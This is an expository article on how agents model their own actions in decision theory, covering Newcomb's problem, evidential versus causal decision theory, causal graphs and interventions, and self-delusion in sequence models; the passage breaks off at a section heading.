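# How an agent must model its own actions to choose among outcomes: causal and functional accounts

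## What an agent must know about its own options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure what its choice will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program, as long as it has more than one possible action and prefers some results to others. To choose, it must compare what would happen under each action, although it will take only one. It therefore needs to represent its own action as a part of the world that it can change in thought while it works out what else would change. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several such representations. In causal accounts, the action is an event at one place and time, and the agent considers what that event would bring about. In functional accounts, the choice is the output of a function or program, which may run in several places, and the agent considers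 what would follow if that output were different.

### Scoring an umbrella

A woman planning a long walk has to decide whether to take an umbrella. She would prefer not to carry it in the sun, but would rather carry it than get wet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses a similar case to introduce the standard terms. An *act* is one of the options the agent compares, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. An *outcome* is the result of an act, described in as much detail as the agent cares about, so "dry and encumbered" and "dry and free" are different outcomes for someone who dislikes carrying things. A *state* is a way the world might be that, together with an act, determines the outcome. The walker also needs a *probability* for each state, most commonly interpreted as her degree of confidence in it, from 0 to 1, and a *utility* for each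 outcome, a number for how much she values it.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | dry, encumbered (utility 5) | dry, encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry, free (utility 10) |

The *expected utility* of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Taking the umbrella has a value of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take it.

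The choice depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose she minds getting wet less, relative to the nuisance of carrying the umbrella, and assigns a utility of 4 to being dry with the umbrella, 2 to being wet and 8 to being dry without it. She still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4.

In symbols, the walker computes arg max f(a): she gives every available act a a score f(a) and picks the act whose score is highest. Decision theory and artificial intelligence typically try to compute something of this form, as Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019). When the score is expected utility,

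f(a) = Σ P_a(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P_a(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent does a. Picking the larger of two numbers is no trouble. The contentious part is the small a attached to P. What does it mean to suppose that one does something, and how could one come to know what follows?

An agent that ignores how the probabilities of outcomes depend on its actions can choose badly even in everyday decisions. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She draws a table with the states "will pass" and "won't pass", and not studying comes out better in both columns because it is more fun. Suppose studying and passing is worth 1 to her, studying and failing −8, passing without study 5, and failing without study −2. If she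 uses the same probability p of passing for both rows, not studying wins by 6 − 2p, which is positive for every p. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't, so studying has an expected value of 0.1 and not studying −0.6.

The student's mistake was to treat the exam result as settled whatever she does. The walker is right to treat the rain that way. Their decision tables have the same form, and nothing in either table shows which one is sound. To tell them apart, the agent must already have a view about which parts of the world depend on its act.

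### Only one act will happen

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests calling the acts in a decision table "possible acts", since the agent will perform only one of them. The walker who takes her umbrella finds out how the walk goes with it, but she has to infer how it would have gone without it. A choice therefore reveals the function f at one point, and the agent fills in the other points from some theory of how the world works. Past choices help if the circumstances were similar, but often they were not. The walker probably left her umbrella at home on days when she had first seen a clear sky, so if she treated the correlation in her diary as causal, she would conclude that taking an umbrella causes rain.

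A deeper problem arises when the agent counts itself as part of the world, because its choice of action is then a fact about the world, just as the weather is. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two characters, Alexei and Emmy.

Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so the game really is a function, from sequences of button presses to sequences of pixels. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows which inputs would yield which outputs. He never has to think about himself, because he does not appear in the game. Demski and Garrabrant use the word *dualistic* for agents like this, which stand outside their environment and touch it only through fixed input and output channels. (Their formal example is Marcus Hutter's AIXI,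 an idealised learner.)

Emmy is an *embedded* agent, meaning that she lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot store a complete and accurate model of it, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else in it. It may also contain other things very like her. Most importantly, nobody has given her a function from actions to outcomes. Her action is, in Demski and Garrabrant's phrase, "just another fact about the environment". Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what makes it true that this action was better than the others.

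Strictly speaking, everyone who makes choices is in Emmy's position, because their brains are part of the physical world, just as the clouds are. The walker can still reason like Alexei, as if she were outside that world, without making a worse decision, because the clouds do not respond to her deliberations. The approximation is likely to fail where something in the environment responds to how the agent decides, or where the agent knows enough about itself to foresee its own decision.

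The most familiar way to read P_a(o) is as the conditional probability of o given a, defined as P(a and o) / P(a). If an agent foresees its own decision and is certain it will not do a, then P(a) = 0 and the fraction becomes 0/0, which is undefined. The agent then has no score for a, so it cannot check whether it was right to rule a out.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi hold that an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is deliberating about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that an agent has no degree of belief about what it will do while it is still deciding. James Joyce disagrees, arguing that an agent may sensibly assign probabilities to any event, including its own acts. The usual way to measure such probabilities is by the bets the agent would accept. Joyce says only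 this method fails, since a bet on an agent's own act may change what it does, much as a thermometer may slightly warm the liquid it measures. He adds that an agent who regards itself as free need not match its beliefs about its acts to the evidence it had beforehand, because its decision gives it new evidence.

Levi's ban seems easy for the walker to follow. It is harder to impose on an agent that could work out its own behaviour by inspecting its parts, because the agent would have to ignore something it can know. The ban also doesn't supply the missing scores. An agent that gives up conditional probabilities needs another way to work out what would happen if it did a, such as the do-operator of causal graphs, which represents an action as a change made from outside.

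### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case that raises these issues, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box holding 1,000 dollars and an opaque box holding either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left that box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent wants only money and knows all of this except what the forecast was.

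| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

We assume the predictor is 99% accurate, meaning that whichever act the agent chooses, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 0.99. Other authors make different assumptions. Nozick describes a being that, as far as you know, has never been wrong about your choices, and whose prediction this time will "almost certainly" be correct. Schwarz's textbook uses 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia article on expected utility uses 90%, but defines accuracy differently, as the probability of the act given the forecast.

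In Newcomb's problem, the money is already either in the box or not when the agent chooses, and the agent can't change that. The story involves no trickery or backward causation. Yet the agent's choice is excellent evidence about whether the money is there. In the umbrella case, rain was both beyond the walker's influence and uncorrelated with her act, so she never had to say which of these facts justified using the same probability of rain in both rows. That question matters in Newcomb's problem, where only the first is true of the money.

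Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, computed by conditioning on the act. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), it chooses the act with the best expected causal consequences. On the standard calculations, an agent facing Newcomb's problem takes one box if it follows EDT and both if it follows CDT. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes more than fifty years of debate with no consensus in sight.

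The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the essential feature of the case is only that an inferior act correlates with a good state that it does nothing to promote. This feature also appears in realistic situations, wherever a medical condition both makes people ill and inclines them to some otherwise harmless habit.

### Three questions for any proposal

The recommended choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the agent represents its own act. Three questions help to specify any such representation: what the agent varies when it considers its options, what it holds fixed as it does so, and where the boundary lies between the agent and its environment.

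An agent can compare outcomes by varying its actions, but it must take care over which actions it counts as options. The philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a hiker, Jane, who comes to a creek. She can ford it, head upstream for an easier crossing, or turn back. She is able to ford it, and doing so has the highest expected utility. But the water is fast and up to mid-thigh, and she seriously doubts that she can get across. Hedden concludes that she ought not to ford it. An action that the agent does not know it can perform is a poor choice for its list of options; "try to ford the creek" would perhaps be better. Hedden thought his case refuted a definition of options used by David Lewis, among others. Schwarz replies that this misreads Lewis, who in 1981 defined options as propositions that the agent can make true *at will*. Other proposals vary something more abstract than an action, such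 as the output of the agent's decision function or its whole rule for turning observations into actions.

To work out what would happen if it acted differently, an agent must decide which facts to hold fixed, and Newcomb's problem has two serious candidates. Suppose the agent is going to take only the opaque box, the million dollars is inside, and the forecast of its choice was correct. If it holds the contents of the box fixed, then had it taken both boxes, it would have left with $1,001,000 and the forecast would have been wrong. If it instead holds the correctness of the forecast fixed, the opaque box would have been empty. It can't hold both fixed, so it needs a principle for deciding which to give up.

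Causal decision theorists hold fixed whatever the agent's act cannot influence. Brian Skyrms's version of causal decision theory (CDT) separates the factors that the act may influence from those it may not, scores each act under every possible combination of the factors outside the agent's influence, and then averages the scores by the probability of each combination. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also evaluates an act at possible worlds that match the actual one in every fact the decision does not causally affect. But he does not think existing CDT is adequate. He says that Newcomb cases support it, but that Arif Ahmed has described other cases that support evidential decision theory (EDT), and that a new account has to get both kinds right.

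The boundary of the agent is the easiest of the three matters to overlook, because whoever states a decision problem has already drawn it. In the version of their essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Demski and Garrabrant observe that succeeding at a decision problem means finding an agent that takes the right action when plugged in. Before anyone can plug in different agents, they must divide the universe into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, "which is most of the work". Emmy is inside the universe and has to make this division herself. If there were two robots of her model, with the same experiences and source code, she might think of herself as controlling one or both, and her answer would change what she takes her options to be.

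The same doubt applies to the predictor, because Nozick's story doesn't say how it makes its forecasts. If it relies on superficial signs, such as a twitch or a family history, the forecast is clearly part of the environment. But it might instead have run a detailed model of the agent's reasoning and read off the answer. An agent that regards that run as an instance of its own decision can no longer hold the forecast fixed, so the column headings of the payoff table, which list the possible forecasts, become part of what it is choosing.

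## Newcomb's boxes in a payoff table: outcomes as a plain function of acts

The standard form of the payoff table comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 built a theory of choice from states, acts and consequences (his word for outcomes), without any causal vocabulary. He defined an act as "a function attaching a consequence to each state of the world" (quoted in Heckerman and Shachter, 1995, *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*). In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be bad. Breaking it into the bowl is the function that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is bad. Breaking it into a saucer first is a different function, which leaves a saucer to wash in either state.

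To score an act a, Savage's agent averages the utilities along its row, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s).

Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* explains that P(s) is the agent's unconditional probability for the state, so it is the same for every act. An act that has a better outcome than another in every state therefore gets the higher score, whatever the probabilities are. This is the *dominance principle*, which the student followed when she decided not to study for her exam.

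Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 treats an act as a proposition, such as "I take only the opaque box". This is the same kind of thing as "the opaque box is full", so the agent can have a degree of belief in either. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways in which it could be true:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(a and s).

The weights are now conditional on the act, so P(a) must be above zero. Gallow (2024) points out in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the equation holds for any *partition*, meaning any list of states of which exactly one is true.

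David Lewis (1981) says in *Causal Decision Theory* that causal relations "go unmentioned" in Jeffrey's theory too. Some people count this in its favour. In the chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz notes that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy, and adds that it would be nice to keep causal notions out of a model of rational choice.

### The same game in two tables

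Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem sorts the possibilities by what the opaque box contains, and suppose its utilities equal the sums in dollars.

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one in each column. If p is the agent's probability that the box is full, taking one box has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p and taking both has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the agent can choose without knowing p.

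The agent could equally well sort the possibilities by whether the predictor was right.

| | Predictor right (0.99) | Predictor wrong (0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Taking one box now has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000, and taking both has an expected payoff of 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. Neither act dominates the other, and one-boxing has by far the higher expected payoff.

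Both tables are correct. They contain the same four sums, with the two entries for taking both boxes swapped, and in each table an act and a state determine exactly one sum. The agent applied Savage's formula properly both times. So a function from acts and states to outcomes does not alone settle what to do. The agent must also specify which states stay fixed as its act varies.

Nozick discussed both tables in 1974, when he answered readers' letters in Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. Many one-boxers had calculated expected values and found that taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy is at least 0.5005. The economist William Bamberger objected that they were comparing the average payoffs of two groups of people instead of the payoffs open to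 one person.

Jeffrey's agent never has to choose between the tables. If it sorts by contents, its probability that the box is full is 0.99 given that it takes one box and 0.01 given that it takes both. Taking one box is then worth 990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, the same values as when it sorts by the predictor's accuracy. The values agree because the agent treats its act as evidence about what is in the box, and causal decision theorists object to its doing so.

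The agent in Savage's theory has to choose among acts. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, conclude that the theory cannot properly express Newcomb's problem, because it requires a probability for each outcome under each act and it isn't clear what those probabilities should be. Whoever fills them in decides whether the agent will act causally, evidentially or in some other way.

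### Which columns may stay fixed

One possible repair is to allow only states that are probabilistically independent of the act. This rule would favour defining the states by whether the predictor is right, since the probability of that is 0.99 whichever act the agent chooses, while the probability that the box is full depends heavily on the act. Nozick considered this rule in his original essay and rejected it.

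Nozick's counterexample in Gardner's column concerns a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S died of a painful inherited disease that strikes people in their middle thirties. T did not have the gene. The gene also gives its carriers a tendency towards a scholar's way of life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he is going to die young. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball because that would make it more likely that T is his father. The man's choice is evidence about who his father is but has no effect on it. Nozick concludes that the dominance principle is safe as long as the acts do not affect the states, even if they are evidence about them.

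On that criterion, the agent should sort by the boxes' contents and take both boxes. But Nozick cautions that whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the case of the two fathers might also be a reason to decide it differently.

"Influence" is also a causal word, and Savage's model doesn't contain it. *Intervention*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes the same complaint about the usual Newcomb table. The table's columns should be outside the agent's control and independent of its act, but the agent's character is a common cause of the forecast and the choice, so that independence fails. The chapter concludes that this is not a legitimate decision problem as it stands. That seems too strict, because the gene is also a common cause in the case of the two fathers, and few people would say that the man there has no legitimate decision to make.

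### States that are themselves functions

Lewis thought that Newcomb's problem and similar cases show that decision theory needs causal distinctions. He puts the causal information into the states. Each state becomes a *dependency hypothesis*, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fully specifies which of the things that matter to the agent can be causally affected by its present acts, and how. In the simplest case, a dependency hypothesis assigns one outcome to each act. Each row of a payoff table is then an act in Savage's sense, a function from states to outcomes, and each column is a state in Lewis's sense, a function from acts to outcomes.

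Newcomb's problem has two acts and four possible sums, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 functions from acts to sums. The problem allows only four of them, because taking one box can pay only 0 or 1,000,000, and taking both can pay only 1,000 or 1,001,000.

| Dependency hypothesis | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Full either way | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Empty either way | 0 | 1,000 |
| Full only if the agent takes one | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
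| Full only if the agent takes both | 0 | 1,001,000 |

Lewis's rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(a and K),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses. As in Savage's formula, the probabilities do not depend on the act. (Lewis also allows K to assign each act a set of chances in place of a single outcome. The term u(a and K) is then an average.)

An agent that sorts by the contents of the box gives all its probability to "full either way" and "empty either way". An agent that sorts by the predictor's accuracy gives 0.99 to "full only if the agent takes one" and 0.01 to "full only if the agent takes both". In general, let m be the probability of "full only if the agent takes one" and n the probability of "full only if the agent takes both". The other two hypotheses favour two-boxing by 1,000 each, and after some cancelling, one-boxing has the higher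 value exactly when

1,000,000 × (m − n) > 1,000,

that is, when m exceeds n by more than 0.001. With m = 0.99 and n = 0.01, one-boxing wins by 979,000. A causal decision theorist sets m and n to zero, because the money is already in the box or not, and then two-boxing wins by 1,000.

Causal decision theory therefore already has a functional form. Everyone in this dispute can accept that outcomes are a function of acts. They disagree about which functions deserve any probability and how to weight them. Lewis admits only functions that describe causal dependence. An evidential decision theorist can accept the same functions but will weight them by P(K | a) instead of P(K). Someone else may think that the agent chooses the output of a decision procedure that the predictor has also run. That person has a reason to admit the function "full only if the agent takes one", even though the act has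 no causal influence on the box.

Opening the opaque box won't settle whether it is full either way or full only if the agent takes one box. If the agent takes only that box and finds a million dollars in it, the result fits both views. Records of earlier games don't settle it either, because they show only what followed the act each player chose. Experimenters usually solve this problem by assigning acts at random, but in Nozick's 1974 version the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to randomise.

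A two-boxer can accept the predictor's whole record and still take both boxes. Robert Stalnaker, in a letter to Lewis published as Stalnaker (1980), holds that after making the rational choice in Newcomb's problem, you should bet that you will not get the million. If you had chosen otherwise, you should have bet that you would get it. He sees no reason for regret, because by acting differently you could have changed "only the fair betting odds, not the facts".

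### Building causation out of responses

Lewis starts with causal dependence and arrives at functions from acts to outcomes. Heckerman and Shachter start with such functions and aim to define cause, because the usual frameworks, such as causal graphs, take either cause or intervention as given. Their only primitives are Savage's acts, consequences and states, and the mapping from an act and a state to a consequence.

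Like Lewis, they treat a state as a function from acts to consequences. They list four states for a smoker who may continue or quit, and who will or will not get cancer. These states follow the same pattern as the four hypotheses about Newcomb's boxes. The smoker, like the person choosing between the boxes, cannot observe which state is actual.

A variable is *unresponsive* to a decision if, in every state that the agent considers possible, it would have the same value whichever act the agent chose. Otherwise it is *responsive*. A variable can be responsive to a decision without being correlated with it. For example, someone who bets on a fair coin has the same chance of winning with heads or tails, but winning is responsive to the bet because, however the coin lands, switching the bet would have switched the result.

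To define cause, Heckerman and Shachter ask what would happen to a variable x if some other variables C stayed the same. C is a set of causes of x with respect to a decision if, for every possible state s and any two acts a and b,

C(s, a) = C(s, b) implies x(s, a) = x(s, b),

and no smaller part of C has this property. In words, an act can change x only by changing C.

Their main example is a physician who recommends for or against a treatment. The patient may or may not take it, and may or may not recover, so each recommendation has four possible results. A state specifies the result of each recommendation, so there are 16 states. The physician considers impossible the four in which the recommendation would change whether the patient recovers without changing whether he takes the treatment. In the other 12, the recommendation affects recovery only if it affects whether he takes the treatment,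 and in some of them it does affect recovery. Taking the treatment is therefore a cause of recovery with respect to the recommendation.

What counts as a cause in this sense depends on the available decisions, and Heckerman and Shachter think this makes the concept clearer. They imagine someone who believes that altering an embryo's chromosomes at conception could change both its gender and its later risk of breast cancer, but that a sex-change operation at birth would not change the risk. If the decision is whether to alter the chromosomes, this person should count gender as a cause of breast cancer, but if it is whether to operate, they should not.

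### The definition applied to Newcomb's boxes

If the agent considers only "full either way" and "empty either way" possible, the contents of the box are unresponsive to its choice, so the choice does not cause them. The predictor's accuracy is responsive, because when the box is full, taking one box makes the forecast correct and taking both makes it wrong. If the agent instead considers only the two hypotheses on which the contents vary with its choice, the predictor's accuracy is unresponsive and the choice causes the contents. Heckerman and Shachter's definition applies equally well in both cases. It determines what the choice causes given the states the agent considers possible, but the agent has to judge which states those are.

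Heckerman and Shachter acknowledge that the state is unresponsive by Savage's definition, and they assume that people can easily answer questions such as "Will the outcome be the same no matter how we choose?" In their experience, decision makers are comfortable with such questions. That is plausible for a physician and a patient, but one-boxers and two-boxers may disagree about the answer in Newcomb's problem.

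One of their theorems sharpens the difficulty. It states that a variable unresponsive to a decision is also probabilistically independent of it, on the grounds that one can learn about the variable by observing the state but not by observing the decision. This in effect assumes that the agent's decision is no evidence about the state. But in Newcomb's problem the agent's choice is strong evidence about the contents of the box. If the agent counts that evidence as probabilistic dependence in the theorem's sense, it must conclude that its choice causes the contents. By the same reasoning, Nozick's baseball player would be a cause of his own parentage. The theorem therefore rules out a state that correlates with a decision without responding to it, which is the combination that makes Newcomb's problem difficult.

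The construction is still useful because, once the agent has said what could vary with its acts, it can work out by logic alone which variables cause which others. The causal assumption remains in the choice of states, but it is now smaller and easier to find. Gallow describes a similar situation among causal decision theorists, in which Skyrms and Lewis disagreed about which notions to take as primitive and which to define, but both accepted that counterfactuals matter to rational choice.

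The assumption can also enter through the list of acts, particularly when acts are propositions, as they are for Jeffrey. Schwarz imagines a quiz show in which raising one's hand means betting that Caesar crossed the Rubicon. A contestant who is unsure of the history could list the option "raise my hand, Caesar having crossed the Rubicon", which would trivially be the best. Schwarz therefore proposes that no option should entail a fact that is outside the agent's control and that the agent doesn't know for certain. This rule correctly excludes "take the opaque box with the million in it" from the options in Newcomb's problem, but an agent can apply it only if the agent already has a view about what it controls.

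## Choosing a treatment: actions as interventions in a causal graph

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with the same disease. Half were severe cases and half were mild. The doctors treated 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 200 of 400 recovered (0.5) | 90 of 100 recovered (0.9) |
| Untreated | 30 of 100 recovered (0.3) | 320 of 400 recovered (0.8) |

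The treated patients recovered more often in both columns. But if we ignore severity and add up each row, 290 of the 500 treated patients recovered (0.58), against 350 of the 500 untreated patients (0.70). The treated group did worse overall because most of its members were severely ill before treatment. Now the agent has to decide whether to treat a new patient without knowing how severe the case is.

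Savage's agent had to judge which facts its act could influence, but its payoff table didn't record that judgement. An agent with a causal graph records it as a set of arrows, then uses a fixed rule to work out the effect of each act.

### Cutting the arrows into the act

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables in which each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, and no path of arrows leads back to its starting point. A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows into it. The hospital's graph has arrows from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery.

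Severity is a *confounder*, a common cause of the act and the outcome that makes them correlate even if the act doesn't affect the outcome. A confounder is *hidden* if the agent can't observe it. The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a patient's unknown genetic predisposition, which influences both the doctor's choice of treatment and how the patient fares.

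Each variable has a probability given its parents, and the probability of a complete description of the case is the product of these:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ),

where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Vᵢ. With s for severity, t for treatment and r for recovery, the hospital's formula is P(s, t, r) = P(s) × P(t | s) × P(r | s, t). The probability that a patient is severely ill, receives treatment and recovers is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2, which matches the 200 patients in the table.

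An *intervention*, do(a), sets a variable to a value from outside and cuts the arrows leading into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's rule for calculating its effects is the *truncated factorisation*, which Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, use to define the do-operator. It is the same product with the factor for the act left out:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(a)) = Π P(vᵢ | paᵢ), over every Vᵢ except A,

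for descriptions in which A has the value a. All other descriptions get probability zero.

At the hospital, the missing factor is P(t | s), the doctors' habit of treating severe cases more often. Without it, the severe and mild cases keep their original weights of one half each:

P(recovery | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

P(recovery | do(don't treat)) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55.

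Conditioning uses the same four recovery rates but weights them by how common each severity is in each treatment group. Of the treated patients, 80% were severe cases, so P(recovery | treated) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. Of the untreated patients, 20% were severe cases, so P(recovery | untreated) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70.

In this notation, evidential decision theory (EDT) scores an act by

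V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

and causal decision theory (CDT) scores it by

U(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

If recovery is worth 1 and any other outcome 0, an agent that takes its probabilities directly from the records will withhold the treatment under EDT and give it under CDT. The CDT agent is right, because treatment improves the chance of recovery in both severe and mild cases. Its calculation is also an instance of Skyrms's version of CDT, with severity as the factor the agent can't influence.

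The rule's result depends on the direction of the arrows as well as on the data. Suppose that "severe" instead described a complication caused by the treatment. The arrow between treatment and severity would then run the other way, and the same 1,000 records would mean that treatment raises the rate of severe complications from 20% to 80%. The act would have no parents, so the intervention would cut no arrows, and do(treat) would give 0.58 against 0.70 for do(don't treat). The agent should now withhold the treatment.

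People seem to reason about their own acts in roughly this way. In the chapter *Decision Making via Graphical Models* (2014), David Danks points out that grey hair is evidence of being over fifty, but dyeing one's hair grey does not make one over fifty. He cites experiments in which people who believed that C causes E concluded that acting on E would not affect C.

### When the two formulas agree

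EDT recommends withholding the treatment only if the agent regards itself as one more doctor of the kind in the records, so that its probability of recovery given that it treats is 0.58. But those doctors had examined their patients, and the new agent has not. If it decides without any clue to the severity, its decision is no evidence about the severity, and the probability should be 0.70.

A doctor who knows the severity doesn't need to choose between the formulas either. She compares 0.5 with 0.3 for a severe case and 0.9 with 0.8 for a mild one, whether she conditions or intervenes. Schulte and Poupart prove that, in general, if the agent's evidence includes the values of all the parents of its act, then P(o | a, evidence) = P(o | do(a), evidence). The two products differ only in the factor P(a | pa), the probability of the act given its parents. Once the agent knows the parents' values,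 that factor is the same for every remaining possibility, so it cancels when the agent rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

They use the result to argue that much of reinforcement learning is already causal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which acts bring reward. An *online* learner acts in its environment and learns from what happens, while an *offline* learner learns from a fixed set of records, which may describe someone else's behaviour. An online learner chooses its acts from its own observations, so it has observed whatever caused those acts. No hidden variable can then influence both its acts and its rewards, so the conditional probabilities it estimates from experience are also the probabilities of what would happen if it intervened.

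Their example is a hockey or soccer player who shoots if and only if he is healthy and close to the goal. He scores if he shoots under those conditions and the goalkeeper is unfit. These three conditions (the player is healthy, he is close to the goal, and the goalkeeper is unfit) are independent and each have probability 1/2. The player knows his health, so when he is healthy and close to the goal, his chance of scoring is 1/2 whether he conditions on shooting or intervenes to shoot. His coach can see his position but not his health. If the coach watches the player shoot from close range, he can infer that the player is healthy, so the chance of a goal is 1/2. If the coach orders a shot from close range, he learns nothing about the player's health, so the chance is 1/4. If he watches the player decline to shoot from close range, he can infer that the player is unfit, so the chance that a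 shot would have gone in is 0.

The coach is an offline learner with a hidden confounder, but not every offline learner has one. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, first trained on the games of human masters. Both players in Go see the whole board, so Schulte and Poupart count the causes of the masters' moves as observed.

The argument rests on their premise that "an agent is transparent to itself". This holds by construction for a program that computes each act from its recorded observations, perhaps with some random numbers added, but it is much less obvious for a person. The premise also doesn't protect a program that learns offline from an expert and then acts on what it has learnt.

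### Taking one's own output as evidence

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) study programs of this last type in *Shaking the foundations*. A *sequence model* is a program that learns to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it. If the sequence records what an expert did and saw, the model predicts the expert's next action. Letting the model perform whatever action it predicts turns it into an agent, but Ortega and colleagues show that this can go wrong even when the model's predictions are perfect.

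In the paper's smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box. A model of these games assigns probability 1/2 to the expert opening each box and correctly predicts that the expert will find the prize.

Now the agent uses the model to play for itself, without knowing where the prize is. It draws a box at random from the model's predictions and gets box 1. If it conditions on the act "open box 1", it reasons as if the expert had chosen. The expert opens box 1 only if the prize is there, so the agent becomes certain of winning. It would have been just as certain if it had drawn box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

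The location of the prize is a confounder, because it causes both the expert's choice and what the expert finds. If the agent treats its own choice as an intervention, it cuts the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, and its probability of winning stays at 1/2. The agent can still learn where the prize is by opening the box, but not from having decided to open it.

In a longer game, the error compounds. The agent faces five slot machines. The best one pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert, who knows which is best, plays it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But if the agent also conditions on its own choice, it multiplies the odds by 6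 (0.6/0.1), since an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Together, the two updates double the odds, so the agent becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it.

Ortega and colleagues published three simulated 20-round runs of each method. When the agent conditioned on its past choices, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won 5 times. When it treated its past choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of each run. Six runs are more a demonstration than a test, but the arithmetic above explains the pattern. The corrected agent in effect follows *Thompson sampling*, a standard method in which an agent draws a guess about the world from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the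 guess were true.

The same reasoning applies to language models, whose actions and observations are both text. The report opens with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant says that the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers. Ortega and colleagues argue that people who write about a menu usually know what is on it, so a sentence about cheeseburgers is good evidence of cheeseburgers. A model that generates such a sentence and then conditions on it treats its own guess as evidence from someone who knew the menu. To avoid this, the model would have to leave out its own words when it infers what the human writers know.

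The harm this does depends on what else the agent observes. If its observations reveal the hidden fact, its past actions add no information about it and the two methods agree, as they do for the doctor who has examined her patient. The difference is large when the observations are ambiguous and the agent cannot collect better ones.

Training can remedy this if an expert who knows the hidden fact is present. The agent chooses its own action, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training procedure penalises the agent for having given the expert's action too low a probability. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem. If the agent departs from the recorded action, the rest of the record no longer applies, and another record that contains the agent's action may come from a game in which the prize was somewhere else. More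 recorded data does not help, because the confounder affected how all of it was collected.

### When the intervention throws away too much

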